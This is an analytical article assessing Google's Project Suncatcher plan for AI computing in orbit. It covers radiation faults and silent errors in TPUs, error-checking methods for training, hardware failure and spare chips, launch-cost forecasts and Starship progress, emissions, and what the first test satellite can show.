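Google's researchers estimated the dose of 150 rad a year with standard software for modeling radiation in space, although Van Berkel writes that Google "observed" it. The estimate assumes shielding of 10 millimeters of aluminum, which weighs 27 kilograms per square meter. Enclosing a computer one meter wide, one meter deep and half a meter high would take 108 kilograms, almost a fifth of the mass of Google's stand-in satellite, although other equipment could provide part of the shielding. Behind two or three millimeters, a more usual thickness, the dose in such an orbit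 is typically around 1,000 rad a year. At that rate, the HBM would reach 2,000 rad in about two years.

Google's conversion from beam-test results to fault rates in orbit may also underestimate how often single particles cause faults. It assumes that equal doses cause equal numbers of faults, but faster protons each deposit less energy in the chip. A 200 MeV proton deposits less than half as much as a 67 MeV proton, so the same dose requires more than twice as many. Thick shielding stops the slower protons and lets the faster ones through. If the faster protons are just as likely to cause a fault, the true rate could be about double Google's estimate.

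Proton tests cannot show how chips would respond to heavier nuclei. At the same speed, an iron nucleus deposits nearly 700 times as much energy along its path as a proton, and 10 millimeters of aluminum does not stop the most energetic ones. Heavy nuclei are rare, but they can cause latchup in chips that withstand protons. Engineers usually test for this with beams of heavy ions, but Google's published results include no such tests. Berkeley Lab has run heavy-ion tests since 1979, including on every generation of GPS satellites.

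The evidence about permanent damage comes from very few chips. If half of all Trillium chips failed before 15,000 rad, a single chip would still have an even chance of passing. The result is reassuring mainly because that dose is 20 times what Google expects in five years, and chips of the same design rarely differ that much. The margin for the HBM is much smaller. The test covered only the TPU and the host's processor and memory, but a satellite also needs power converters, storage drives and laser transceivers.

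Each new TPU would need its own beam test because it may respond differently to radiation than earlier ones. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which proposes a fault-tolerant AI accelerator for satellites, explains that smaller transistors have made each bit less vulnerable, but AI accelerators contain so many more bits that their total error rate rises. A fault in a part that many arithmetic units share, such as the scheduler, can spread to all of them. Google's researchers add that the improvement per bit does not continue beyond the 5-nanometer generation of chips.

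Corruptions would average one every 20 minutes, but the rate would vary widely. The belt of trapped protons comes closest to the ground over the South Atlantic and South America, and a satellite at 650 kilometers passes through this region on several orbits a day. All 81 satellites would cross it together. During a solar storm, extra protons would reach them near the poles, where the Earth's magnetic field gives the least protection. The South Atlantic crossings are predictable, so software could save its work before each one and check results more often during it.

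Experience in orbit is still short. Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, a processor built for data centers, in November 2025 and ran one of Google's AI models on it, according to NPR. Google's satellite was working normally at the end of October 2026, Stanciuc reports, and the company now plans to test how well its TPUs withstand radiation. If the design paper's dose estimate applies, each TPU had absorbed only about 12 rad by the end of October. At the measured error rate, even a chip that had run the whole time would probably have had at most one silent error.

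Older evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues cite the Spaceborne Computers, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NASA ran on the International Space Station, as evidence that general-purpose computers can work in orbit. But nine of the first machine's 20 solid-state drives failed during its stay from 2017 to 2019. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) cites earlier work that found Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for cameras and other devices, suited only to short missions in low Earth orbit. Other TPUs may not tolerate radiation dose as well as Trillium does.

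### Catching silent errors

Silent corruption also disrupts training on Earth. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites reports that it disturbed Google's Gemini training every one to two weeks and Meta's Llama 3 training six times in 54 days.

TikTok's owner ByteDance has measured the rate in more detail. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one per 220 years of processor time. A TPU in orbit would have roughly 2,000 silent errors in that time. The two counts measure somewhat different things, since one incident on the ground can include many wrong results.

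ByteDance traced its incidents to 13 permanently faulty processors, which it could remove, but radiation affects every chip in the cluster, so removing some would not help. Radiation errors are easier to confirm, though, because repeating the disturbed calculation on the same chip will almost certainly give the right result. A faulty processor can make the same kind of error again or work correctly for a long time. One of ByteDance's failed in only one of 50 identical test runs.

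Lei and colleagues detect errors with a checksum. When a chip multiplies two tables of numbers, A × B = C, adding up each row of C should give the same numbers as adding up each row of B and multiplying A by those sums. This check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. AI chips round numbers heavily, which can hide small errors, so the system uses the more precise running totals that the processors keep internally. It then repeats any suspicious calculation when the processor would otherwise be idle. On jobs with about 10,000 processors, the checks and repeated calculations slowed training by 0.86%.

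If Google caught each error right away, correcting it would take little time. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights, a training round takes about six seconds, so repeating one round every 20 minutes would waste 0.5% of the time. Errors that went unnoticed for hours would waste much more, because the cluster would have to return to an older saved copy of the model and redo all the training since then.

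The damage from an undetected error depends on where it occurs. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits while training two small language models. Many of these errors made the models' error score jump sharply, but it recovered in later rounds of training. The most lasting damage came from errors in the numbers that determine how much weight a model gives each earlier word. These errors barely changed the score at first, so a system that checks only for sudden jumps could miss them.

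Errors in gradients depend more on the gradients' size. Computers store gradients in a form of scientific notation, so a flipped bit in the exponent can make a very small gradient enormous. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the gradients by a large power of two during the calculation, so that a flip is more likely to shrink a number than to inflate it. They also compute the attention numbers twice and compare each chip's results with the others'. Together these measures slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

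The tests were harsher than what Google expects in orbit. They corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, in 1% of the training rounds. In orbit, the cluster of 3,000 TPUs would have an error in about 0.5% of rounds if each round lasted six seconds. A particle would usually corrupt far fewer than 100,000 numbers, unless it hit a part that many units share. Silent corruption looks manageable in training, with a slowdown of a few percent. But the tested models had at most about one billion weights, and nobody has published results from training a large model under radiation.

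Memory errors that the chip detects but cannot repair may be a greater nuisance than silent corruption. They occur less often, but each one can stop a job that needs all its chips at once. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Meta's training would have one failure of any kind every 18 minutes on 100,000 processors. At that rate, 3,000 processors would have one every ten hours, whereas memory errors and crashes from radiation would interrupt the cluster about every 50 minutes.

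With that many processors, a conventional restart took Meta up to ten minutes. Meta reduced the delay to three minutes by letting healthy groups of processors continue while the affected group recovered. If Google's cluster needed the same times and was interrupted every 50 minutes, it would lose 20% of its training time with conventional restarts and 6% with Meta's method. A smaller cluster should restart faster. DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separately and seldom exchange results, would also limit how many chips one fault can stop. A satellite answering questions could often reload damaged data from a neighbor, because the model's weights do not change during that work.

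### How often chips fail on the ground

AI hardware breaks down often even without radiation. In a Meta training job on about 32,000 processors, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Hardware caused 78% of them, and the most common cause was HBM, the type of memory most sensitive to radiation dose in Google's test.

Many interruptions end with a reboot, so satellite designers need to know how many chips fail permanently. Meta's report on Llama 3 listed 148 failures of processors and 72 of their memory in 54 days, among 16,384 processors. That is about 9% a year, although some of those processors may have recovered. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a higher hardware failure rate of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters. Many of those failures required repair by the manufacturer.

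Turyshev calculates what permanent losses do to the cost of computing in orbit:

cost factor = λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

Here λ is the rate of loss per year and T is the planned life in years. The factor compares the cost of each unit of computing with the cost if nothing failed. The table shows the factor for a five-year life. Its last two rows are calculated from IBM's rates and are a worst case in which failed hardware never recovers.

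| Rate of permanent loss | Still working after five years | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 61% | 1.27 |
| 20% a year | 37% | 1.58 |
| 2% a month | 30% | 1.73 |
| 5% a month | 5% | 3.2 |

Google could reduce early failures by running the chips for several weeks before launch and replacing those that fail, but this would not prevent aging. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), another study from ByteDance, found that processors often begin to corrupt data only after long use, and that some pass general stress tests but fail on particular training data. The system it describes finds faulty processors by repeating the exact work that went wrong. Satellites would need similar software to identify a bad chip and switch it off.

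### Spare chips instead of repairs

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the simplest substitute for repair is redundant provisioning, which means launching more hardware than the system needs. At a loss rate of 9% a year, a satellite would have to start with 94 TPUs to have 60 left after five years. If its solar panels also lost 15% of their output, as Turyshev assumes, they could power only about 51 TPUs at the end, so 80 at launch would be enough. The spares could stay off until needed, so they would add mass and cost but draw no power.

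Without spares, random failures would leave some satellites with fewer working chips than others. If each started with 60 chips, the average satellite would have 55 working after a year, but the worst of the 81 would probably have only about 50. If every satellite received the same share of a training job, the others would have to wait for that one to finish. Google would need to give less work to satellites with fewer working chips or put spare chips on every satellite.

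Robots could do some repairs. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* describes a one-megawatt data center of ten 100-kilowatt spacecraft, plus one in reserve. Robots would replace computer cartridges, pumps and radiator panels from a stock kept in orbit. The replaceable parts, tools, stock and reserve spacecraft would raise the system's mass by about a quarter, from 49 to 61 tons in the paper's middle planning estimate. Remotely controlled robots have replaced batteries and cameras on the International Space Station, but robots have not made the hundreds of routine, automatic replacements this plan requires.

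Such a service suits Google's design less well. A robot would have to travel between 81 satellites without disturbing their formation or blocking their laser links, and each satellite holds few chips. Replacing a whole satellite is simpler, as long as the old one can still steer out of the cluster. Replacement also brings newer chips, which matters because AI hardware often becomes outdated before it wears out. For the same reason, losing a five-year-old TPU matters less than losing a new one.

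Brandon Lucia, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, told NPR that being in orbit multiplies the cost and complexity of upkeep "by a factor of 10, maybe a factor of 100". If that applied to every repair, hardly any would be worth making, which is a good reason to launch spares. But spares cost money even if nothing fails, so computing in orbit would need some other large advantage to offset their cost.

Spares offer little protection against faults that all the satellites share. The satellites would be copies of one design, so a bad batch of parts or a faulty software update could disable many of them at once. The study of megawatt-class data centers recommends installing each update on one unimportant machine first, watching it for a set time, then updating the others one group at a time. The software should restore the previous version automatically if errors, temperature or power use rise. Each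 satellite also needs a permanent recovery copy of its software and a slow, separate command link, so operators can still reach it when its main computers fail.

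## Mass and launch cost

Spare chips, radiators and shielding all add weight, and weight costs money to launch. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, expressed doubts about data centers in space in February 2026 partly because racks of servers are heavy, Fortune reported. A satellite's total weight matters less than its weight for each kilowatt it supplies:

launch cost per kilowatt = price per kilogram × kilograms per kilowatt

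Turyshev calculates that for a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt, every $100 cut from the launch price per kilogram saves $4,000 per kilowatt. Engineers can also reduce launch costs by making the satellite lighter. Removing 10 kilograms per kilowatt saves $36,000 per kilowatt when launch costs $3,600 per kilogram, but only $2,000 when it costs $200.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect weight to matter even after launch prices fall, because a launch can't cost less than the fuel it uses. They eventually want to merge the chips, radiator and solar panel into one unit, as smartphone makers merged many separate chips into one. The panels that Gaalema and colleagues propose are an early version of this idea. Their satellite would weigh about 9 kilograms per kilowatt, less than half as much as the Starlink V2 Mini, which Google uses as a stand-in.

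### The launched power price

To compare satellites with power plants, Google's researchers spread the launch cost over the years a satellite works. They call the result the launched power price:

launched power price = price per kilogram × mass / (power × lifetime)

The V2 Mini weighs 575 kilograms, generates about 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. At $3,600 per kilogram, the researchers' figure for a reusable Falcon 9, launching it costs about $2.1 million. Spread over the satellite's power output and lifetime, that gives a launched power price of about $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, the price would be about $810.

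| Satellite | Kilograms per kilowatt | Lifetime | Launched power price at $3,600/kg | At $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink V2 Mini | 21 | 5 years | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink V1 | 37 | 5 years | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| OneWeb | 188 | 5 years | $135,800 | $7,500 |
| Iridium | 430 | 12.5 years | $124,600 | $6,900 |

OneWeb and Iridium satellites relay internet traffic and phone calls, which takes little power, so they had no need for large solar panels. Iridium's launch cost per kilowatt per year is slightly lower than OneWeb's, even though its satellites weigh much more per kilowatt, because they last two and a half times as long. Google could also lower this cost by making its satellites last longer, but their chips would be more outdated by the end.

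American data centers pay 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour and need 9% to 40% more electricity than their computers use, mostly for cooling. They therefore spend $570 to $3,000 a year on electricity for each kilowatt of computing. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, the V2 Mini's figure is $810 a year per kilowatt, or about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, so launching solar panels could cost about as much as buying electricity. At today's launch prices, it costs at least five times as much.

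### How Google arrives at $200 per kilogram

The forecast is based on a learning curve, a pattern in which the price of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Solar panel prices have fallen about 20% per doubling for more than 40 years. Google's researchers find that SpaceX's launch price has fallen at a similar rate with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. The price fell from at least $30,000 per kilogram on its first rocket, Falcon 1, to about $1,800 on Falcon Heavy in 2018, when the company had launched about 400 tons.

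Getting from $1,800 to $200 means dividing the price by nine. Each doubling multiplies the price by 0.8, so this takes almost ten doublings:

0.8ⁿ = 200 / 1,800, so n ≈ 9.85

400 tons × 2^9.85 ≈ 370,000 tons

At 200 tons per Starship, that would take about 1,800 flights, or 180 a year for ten years. If SpaceX launched only 104,000 tons, the price would still fall to about $300 per kilogram, and launched power for the V2 Mini would cost about $1,200 per kilowatt per year.

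Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the mass required. Doubling the starting price multiplies it by more than eight. The researchers acknowledge this sensitivity and say that other reasonable choices of data give learning rates of 18% to 24%. The first three rows of the table below use their starting point, and the other rows use different ones.

| Starting price | Mass launched by then | Fall per doubling | Further mass to reach $200 | 200-ton flights a year, over ten years |
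|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | 400 tons | 20% | 370,000 tons | 180 |
| $1,800 | 400 tons | 18% | 860,000 tons | 430 |
| $1,800 | 400 tons | 24% | 102,000 tons | 51 |
| $3,600 | 400 tons | 20% | 3.2 million tons | 1,600 |
| $900 | 6,400 tons | 20% | 680,000 tons | 340 |
| $600 | 6,400 tons | 20% | 190,000 tons | 94 |

The starting price of $1,800 per kilogram favors Google's case. Harper's *The $200/kg Threshold* points out that this is Falcon Heavy's price with a maximum payload. No Falcon Heavy has carried a payload close to that maximum.

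Launches since 2018 offer another check on the forecast. Dinner (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*, reports more than 11,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, which together weigh several thousand tons. If SpaceX has launched 6,400 tons in all, its total has doubled four times since Falcon Heavy's first flight, and the curve predicts a price of about $740 per kilogram. Falcon 9 still costs several times that much. The prediction looks better if the curve includes Starship, which SpaceX has reportedly sold for $600 to $900 per kilogram. Prices have fallen in steps as new rockets arrived, so the forecast depends mainly on whether Starship works as planned.

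Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also estimate Starship's cost from its planned size and parts. Without reuse, a flight would cost SpaceX about $460 per kilogram of payload. Using every part ten times would reduce this to $60 or less, and using them a hundred times would reduce it to about $15. If refurbishment between flights cost 15% of the vehicle's price instead of the assumed 1%, the $15 figure would rise to $38. Fuel alone costs about $8 per kilogram of payload.

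*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by the research organization Forethought, gets similar results: $475 without reuse, $228 if only the booster flies ten times, and $93 if both stages do. Most of the difference from Google's estimate at ten uses comes from payload, which Forethought puts at 150 tons per flight and Google at 200.

These figures are SpaceX's costs, however, and Google would also have to pay SpaceX's profit margin. At a margin of 75%, the highest estimate that Google's researchers cite, a cost of $60 becomes a price of about $240. SpaceX plans its own computing satellites and could launch them at cost, a quarter of that price. Competition would narrow the gap, but Forethought considers rival rockets several years behind. Baiju Bhatt, whose startup Cowboy Space is building its own rockets for orbital data centers, expects launch capacity to stay scarce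 for several years, according to Quartz.

### Starship at the end of 2026

Starship made its 12th to 15th flights in 2026. Flight 12, on 22 May, introduced the current version, V3 (Wall, *SpaceX will launch Starship, the world's largest rocket, on critical Flight 13*, 2026). Spaceflight Now described Flight 13, in July, as mostly successful, although the booster hit the water hard (*Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight*, 2026). Flight 14, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit and release working satellites there (Aviation Week, *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks*, 2026). Flight 15 carried another 26 Starlink V3 satellites to orbit on 13 November.

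The next day, SpaceX caught the returning upper stage with the arms of its launch tower. CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket after fiery plunge* (2026) calls this the first recovery of a Starship from orbit. In May, Forethought had listed such a recovery among the main steps still missing. SpaceX has not yet reused an upper stage. Dinner reports that it has reused two boosters of an earlier version, but that it called off the catch of Flight 15's booster and has not recovered any V3 booster.

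Starship's Flight 16 could lift off on 16 December at the earliest, 33 days after Flight 15, which would be the shortest gap between Starship flights so far, according to Lausson (2026) in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*. At that rate, SpaceX would fly about 11 times a year, but it would have to average about 200 flights a year from 2027 on to launch Google's 370,000 tons by the end of 2035. Lausson (2026) also reports, in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*, that Flight 16 will not test reuse, because both stages are new, and that launches from Florida may have to wait until February.

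SpaceX expects Starship V3 to carry up to 100 tons and later versions 200, according to ISS Tracker's *Starship underpins SpaceX's growth ambitions*. At 100 tons per flight, the number of flights in Google's forecast doubles. Starship will also carry less than these figures to the dawn-dusk orbit, because a rocket heading over the poles cannot use the Earth's eastward rotation. From Texas, it has to supply roughly half a kilometer per second more velocity than a rocket flying due east. If the empty upper stage and its landing fuel weigh 150 tons, this extra velocity alone reduces a 100-ton payload by about a third.

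The best public evidence of Starship's price is a contract in which the space company Voyager Technologies agreed to pay $90 million for one launch of its planned space station. The blog Live in the Future, citing Voyager's disclosure, calculates a price of $600 per kilogram if the rocket carries 150 tons, or $900 if it carries 100. SpaceX's own financial filing gives no verified Starship cost per kilogram, according to New Space Economy. Lower figures are projections, and SatNews' *Projected Starship Cost Collapse Redefines Low Earth Orbit Infrastructure Economics* (2026) reports that investment banks expect prices to fall from about $2,700 per kilogram on Falcon 9 toward $100 on Starship.

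A price per kilogram also holds only if the rocket is full. Contrary Research explains that a customer who books a whole flight pays for the empty space too. Google's example cluster of 81 satellites would weigh only 47 tons if each matched the V2 Mini. Launching it alone for $90 million would cost about $1,900 per kilogram, giving a launched power price of about $7,900.

SpaceX's long-term goal goes far beyond Google's forecast. According to New Space Economy (2026), SpaceX says in its prospectus that it aims to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which would mean launching about one million tons on thousands of flights. That is 10 kilograms per kilowatt, less than the 14 that SpaceX gives for its first computing satellite.

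### What the comparison leaves out

Google's researchers compare the cost of launching a power supply with a utility bill, but they say this is not a full economic analysis. The utility bill already covers the cost of building the power plant, while the launched power price excludes the cost of building the satellite.

Even for power alone, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the electricity price on Earth is per kilowatt of computing and the launched power price is per kilowatt of new solar panels. Counting only the 17.5 kilowatts left for computing at the end of the stand-in satellite's life raises the launched power price from $810 to about $1,300. The satellite would also need more radiator. At the 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt that Turyshev considers realistic, launch at $200 per kilogram would cost about $1,400 to $2,400 per kilowatt of computing each year. That is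 still within the range of American electricity prices, but no longer near the bottom.

Building the satellite could easily cost more than launching it. At $1,000 per kilogram, which would be very cheap for a spacecraft, the 575 kg stand-in would cost $575,000 before Google added any AI chips. Dividing that by the satellite's power and lifetime, as with the launch cost, gives $4,100 per kilowatt per year, about five times the $810 for launch.

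Google's tight formation needs laser terminals to link its satellites, an expense that other designs avoid. At $100,000 each, the 280 terminals for links between direct neighbors would cost $28 million, three times as much as launching all 81 satellites at $200 per kilogram. Ground stations are expensive too, but many clusters can share them. Turyshev estimates that an optical station costs $5 million to $50 million. Five would cost at least $18,000 per kilowatt of computing if they served a single cluster, but at most $250 if they served clusters totaling a gigawatt.

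All this hardware has to be replaced about every five years. On Earth, an operator can install new chips in an old building, but in orbit the panels and radiators burn up along with the outdated chips. Turyshev accounts for this by adding the yearly rate of technical progress to the failure rate. With losses of 10% a year, the cost factor is 1.27, and it rises to 1.93 if new chips also improve by 20% a year. Chips on the ground become outdated just as fast, so part of this increase applies there too.

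Leaving out the chips is more defensible, because both kinds of data center need them. Google's researchers also leave out buildings and other infrastructure on Earth, which makes satellites compare less favorably, because a satellite replaces those as well as the power supply.

### Independent estimates

Turyshev includes the cost of power equipment, cooling and buildings, which is $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt for an AI data center on Earth. A satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt can match this only if building and launching it costs no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. By Turyshev's figures, a Falcon 9 launch alone costs about $3,400 per kilogram. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links and operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

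This test leaves out two large factors: electricity bills on Earth, which favor satellites, and the short life of satellites, which counts against them. If the infrastructure on Earth lasts 20 years, as Forethought assumes, infrastructure and electricity together cost about $1,100 to $5,000 per kilowatt per year, before interest. To match that, a satellite that lasts five years can cost at most about $130 to $630 per kilogram, including launch. If launch costs $200 per kilogram, about $430 is left for building the satellite where power on Earth is most expensive, and nothing where it is cheap.

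Turyshev expects computing in orbit to become worthwhile first for data that is already in space, for example when a satellite sorts its own images before sending them down. Google's plan to serve users on Earth is the hardest case in the study.

Forethought's estimate is more favorable. It covers the total cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years, and every case includes $25.6 billion of computer hardware.

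| Data center | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, own power with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg, servers 17% lighter | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg, servers 54% lighter | $30.3 billion |

Forethought estimates that solar panels in orbit match off-grid solar on Earth for the cost of continuous power alone when launch costs about $250 per kilogram, close to Google's threshold. With everything else included, the threshold falls to about $100. Google's $200 target would therefore probably not be low enough even in this study, the more optimistic of the two.

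The main disagreement is about how cheap and light the satellites can be. Forethought expects radiators to weigh 3 to 6 kilograms per kilowatt, compared with 12.5 in Turyshev's main example. In the $100 case, launch and satellites together cost $9.4 billion. One of Forethought's growth scenarios launches about 4 gigawatts on 1,095 flights, which implies roughly 41 kilograms per kilowatt. If the cost model is based on a similar mass, launch costs about $4.1 billion, and the satellites have to cost about $130 per kilogram, excluding their computers. Nobody has built spacecraft that cheaply. Forethought is more cautious about failures. It assumes that hardware losses of 9% a year require about 40% more launches and equipment, while Turyshev's formula gives about 25%.

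The consulting firm BCG (2026) estimates that computing in orbit currently costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as computing on Earth. It expects the gap to narrow, but considers orbital data centers unlikely to compete on cost even if they become technically feasible at scale within five to ten years. Vale (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in *What if AI data centres were put in space?*, also finds that the main barrier is economic and that future launch costs are a key factor.

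Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that launching a system with 1,000 processors would cost about $74,000 per processor on Falcon 9, but $1,600 at SpaceX's long-term target for Starship. The Starship figure would be small compared with the price of a leading AI processor. But the estimate assumes that each processor and its share of the satellite weigh a little over 16 kilograms. By Turyshev's figures, even a processor that used only one kilowatt would require at least twice that mass.

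Beals told NPR in October 2026 that technical success would not help much if the system were "always going to be too expensive to be practical". He expects cheaper computing in orbit to take longer than five years, which fits Google's forecast of launch prices in the mid-2030s and Pichai's remark that such data centers would seem normal in "a decade or so". Elon Musk has said space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. That would require SpaceX to make reuse routine, increase its flight rate many times over and start mass-producing a new kind of satellite, all at the same time.

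### Emissions from launch and re-entry

Starship burns methane, so launching the satellites would emit carbon dioxide even though their solar panels emit none in orbit. Forethought estimates that each flight uses about 4,500 tons of fuel and oxygen. Roughly 1,000 tons of that would be methane, which produces about 2,700 tons of carbon dioxide when burned. At 100 tons of payload per flight and 21 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, launch emissions come to between 13 and 36 grams per kilowatt-hour over five years, compared with about 400 grams for a gas-fired power plant.

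This gives some support to a prediction by Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, that data centers in space will cause a tenth of the carbon emissions of those on Earth, launch included, as Fortune reported. The prediction holds only if the data centers on Earth run on fossil fuels, since wind and nuclear power already emit about as little as the rockets would. The estimate above also omits emissions from making the satellites and from any methane leaks. But ASCEND, a European study of data centers in orbit, found that they would need a new launcher with a tenth of the emissions, according to Fudzilla.

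Besides carbon dioxide, rockets release soot and water vapor high in the atmosphere, where they can linger for years. Old satellites burn up on reentry and leave particles of aluminum oxide, which may damage the ozone layer. A one-gigawatt system of V2 Mini-sized satellites would send about 4,100 tons of hardware back into the atmosphere every year. Scientists do not yet know how much harm that would do.

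## The three test satellites and what they can show

Google has launched one test satellite and plans to launch two more in 2027. It can use them to find out whether its chips, cooling and laser links work in orbit, but it can't test what a launch will cost in 2035.

### The satellite in orbit

The first satellite launched from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on 1 October 2026 on a Falcon 9. The flight, Transporter-18, was a rideshare, in which many customers split the cost of one rocket. Planet, which built the satellite for Google, had announced in August that the flight would carry 19 of its own satellites (Planet, 2026).

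Stanciuc, citing TechCrunch, reports that the satellite's solar panels generate up to one kilowatt. That is about 1/28 of the power Google's stand-in satellite generates, and it requires less than four square meters of panel.

Before the launch, Google tested its chips in a proton beam and also tested the satellite on the ground. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, a rocket's ten-minute climb to orbit subjects a spacecraft to as much as 10 times the force of gravity, and individual components such as the TPUs to 50 to 100 times. The team shook the satellite hard along all three axes at the frequencies of a launch. NPR reports that the team also put it in a thermal vacuum chamber, which imitates the airlessness and temperatures of space.

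The satellite was operating as expected in early October, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (2026). The team then spent about three weeks checking the satellite's systems one by one. IT之家's *太空里也能跑AI？* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions that the team switched on the host computer and the tray that holds the TPUs, then ran early machine-learning tests. The model wrote the haiku at the end of the month. The team also asked it for limericks and had it report on the condition of the satellite's systems.

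These results show that the host computer, the radio, the software and at least one TPU survived the launch and work together. Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026) overstates them with its claim that Google "has confirmed the viability of running large-scale AI data centres in space". Writing a haiku is very little work for a TPU. A model reads through its weights about once for each token it writes, and a Trillium chip can read its entire 32 gigabytes of memory in about 20 milliseconds. If the satellite carries Trillium chips, the haiku's 20 or so tokens took at most about half a second, which is too short to heat anything much.

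### Why the chips run for only 15 or 20 minutes

Longer runs will reveal more about the cooling, but the satellite can sustain them only briefly. NPR gives a limit of 15 minutes and attributes it to heat. Stanciuc gives about 20 minutes, with only one of the four TPUs running at a time, and attributes both restrictions to limited power. IT之家 cites both heat and power.

Power probably limits how many chips can run at once, and heat limits how long they can run. One TPU and its host computer should need less than a kilowatt, so the solar panels could power them continuously in sunlight. But if they give off 600 watts, a 15-minute run produces 540 kilojoules of heat, enough to warm 20 kilograms of aluminum by 30°C. The satellite's metal can absorb much of this heat during the run, and the radiators can release it afterward. With one run per orbit, the radiators would have to emit only about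 90 watts on average, less than a sixth of what continuous operation would require.

A working data center could not rely on these pauses, because its chips would run almost all the time. According to Information Age, the pauses are needed because a TPU produces more than 100,000 watts of heat per square meter, while a radiator emits only about 300. To run without pausing, a satellite would need a radiator with more than 300 times the area of the chip.

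Even short runs can test parts of the cooling system that ground tests can't. On Earth, even in a vacuum chamber, gravity helps or hinders the liquid returning to the hot end of a heat pipe. In orbit, temperature sensors along the path from chip to radiator could show where most of the temperature drop occurs, which Google needs to know to design a larger system. Over a year, they could also show whether sunlight is darkening the radiators' coating and making it absorb more heat.

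It is less clear whether the satellite is testing pumps. Information Age describes pumped loops of fluid as well as heat pipes, while Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions only heat pipes and radiators.

### What a year can reveal about radiation

Google wants the mission to last a year. Its chips will absorb radiation throughout, even when they are off, but they can only make errors while they are on. If Google ran one TPU for 15 to 20 minutes in every orbit, the TPU would run for 56 to 75 days in total. At the rate from the proton test, nine silent errors per TPU per year, the mission would produce one or two.

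A count that small can't confirm the proton test. There is about a one in five chance that no silent error would occur. Fast protons could cause more faults than Google assumed. If that made the true rate twice as high, the expected count would be three or four errors, but Google could easily see only one or two by chance.

The mission can show even less about latchup, a short circuit that heavy nuclei can cause. A year without a latchup would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 15 to 20 per TPU per year of running. Google needs a rate far below one per year because the chip has to last five years. Putting the chip in a heavy-ion beam for a few hours would be a better test.

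Google estimates that each chip will absorb about 150 rad during the year, a thirteenth of the dose at which the high-bandwidth memory became irregular in the beam test. A satellite that still works in October 2027 would therefore not show that the hardware can last five years. But Google could check its dose estimate if the satellite carries a radiation sensor. The flight will also expose parts that the beam test left out, including the power converters and storage. A year may be long enough to find a weak part like the solid-state drives in the first Spaceborne Computer.

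To apply the results to the planned cluster, Google will have to correct for the satellite's orbit. Information Age puts the satellite at 800 kilometers, where radiation is considerably stronger than at the cluster's planned 650. That would be unusually high for a Transporter mission, since most have released their satellites at 500 to 600 kilometers, where radiation is weaker. NPR writes that the panels will almost never be in shade, as in a dawn-dusk orbit. But earlier Transporter missions mostly went to orbits that cross the equator closer to midday and pass through the Earth's shadow on every lap. If this satellite did too, its parts will warm and cool about 15 times a day all year, a harsher test than the planned orbit would be. A Google employee quoted by Stanciuc wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy, so the satellite has a battery in either case.

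### Starcloud's earlier test

Starcloud ran a language model on a data-center chip in orbit before Google did. 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026) reports that the Nvidia H100 Starcloud launched in November 2025 was running Google's Gemma about a month later. In December, Starcloud also used the chip to train a small model, nanoGPT, on the works of Shakespeare. Google's claim to a first applies only to TPUs.

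Starcloud showed that a chip can train a model in orbit, which Google has not yet reported doing. It used nanoGPT, a teaching program whose standard Shakespeare exercise takes about three minutes on a single processor of the generation before the H100. Silent errors threaten training more than any other work, but at the rate Google measured for its own chips, a three-minute run would have only about one chance in 20,000 of being disturbed. A test of whether radiation spoils training would have to last for months or use many chips.

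Starcloud's satellite and Google's first one are both limited as tests of Suncatcher because each flies alone and carries a few chips at most. Google's adds evidence about its own TPUs and their cooling, and it lets Google compare the same type of chip in a particle beam and in orbit. Suncatcher's distinguishing idea, a computer divided among satellites, can't be tested until the pair flies.

### How two satellites became three

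When Google (2025) announced the project in November 2025, it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Planet said at the time that they would test the TPUs in space and "flying in tandem with high bandwidth cross link communications". The plan had not changed by May 2026, when Quartz reported that two satellites would launch before early 2027.

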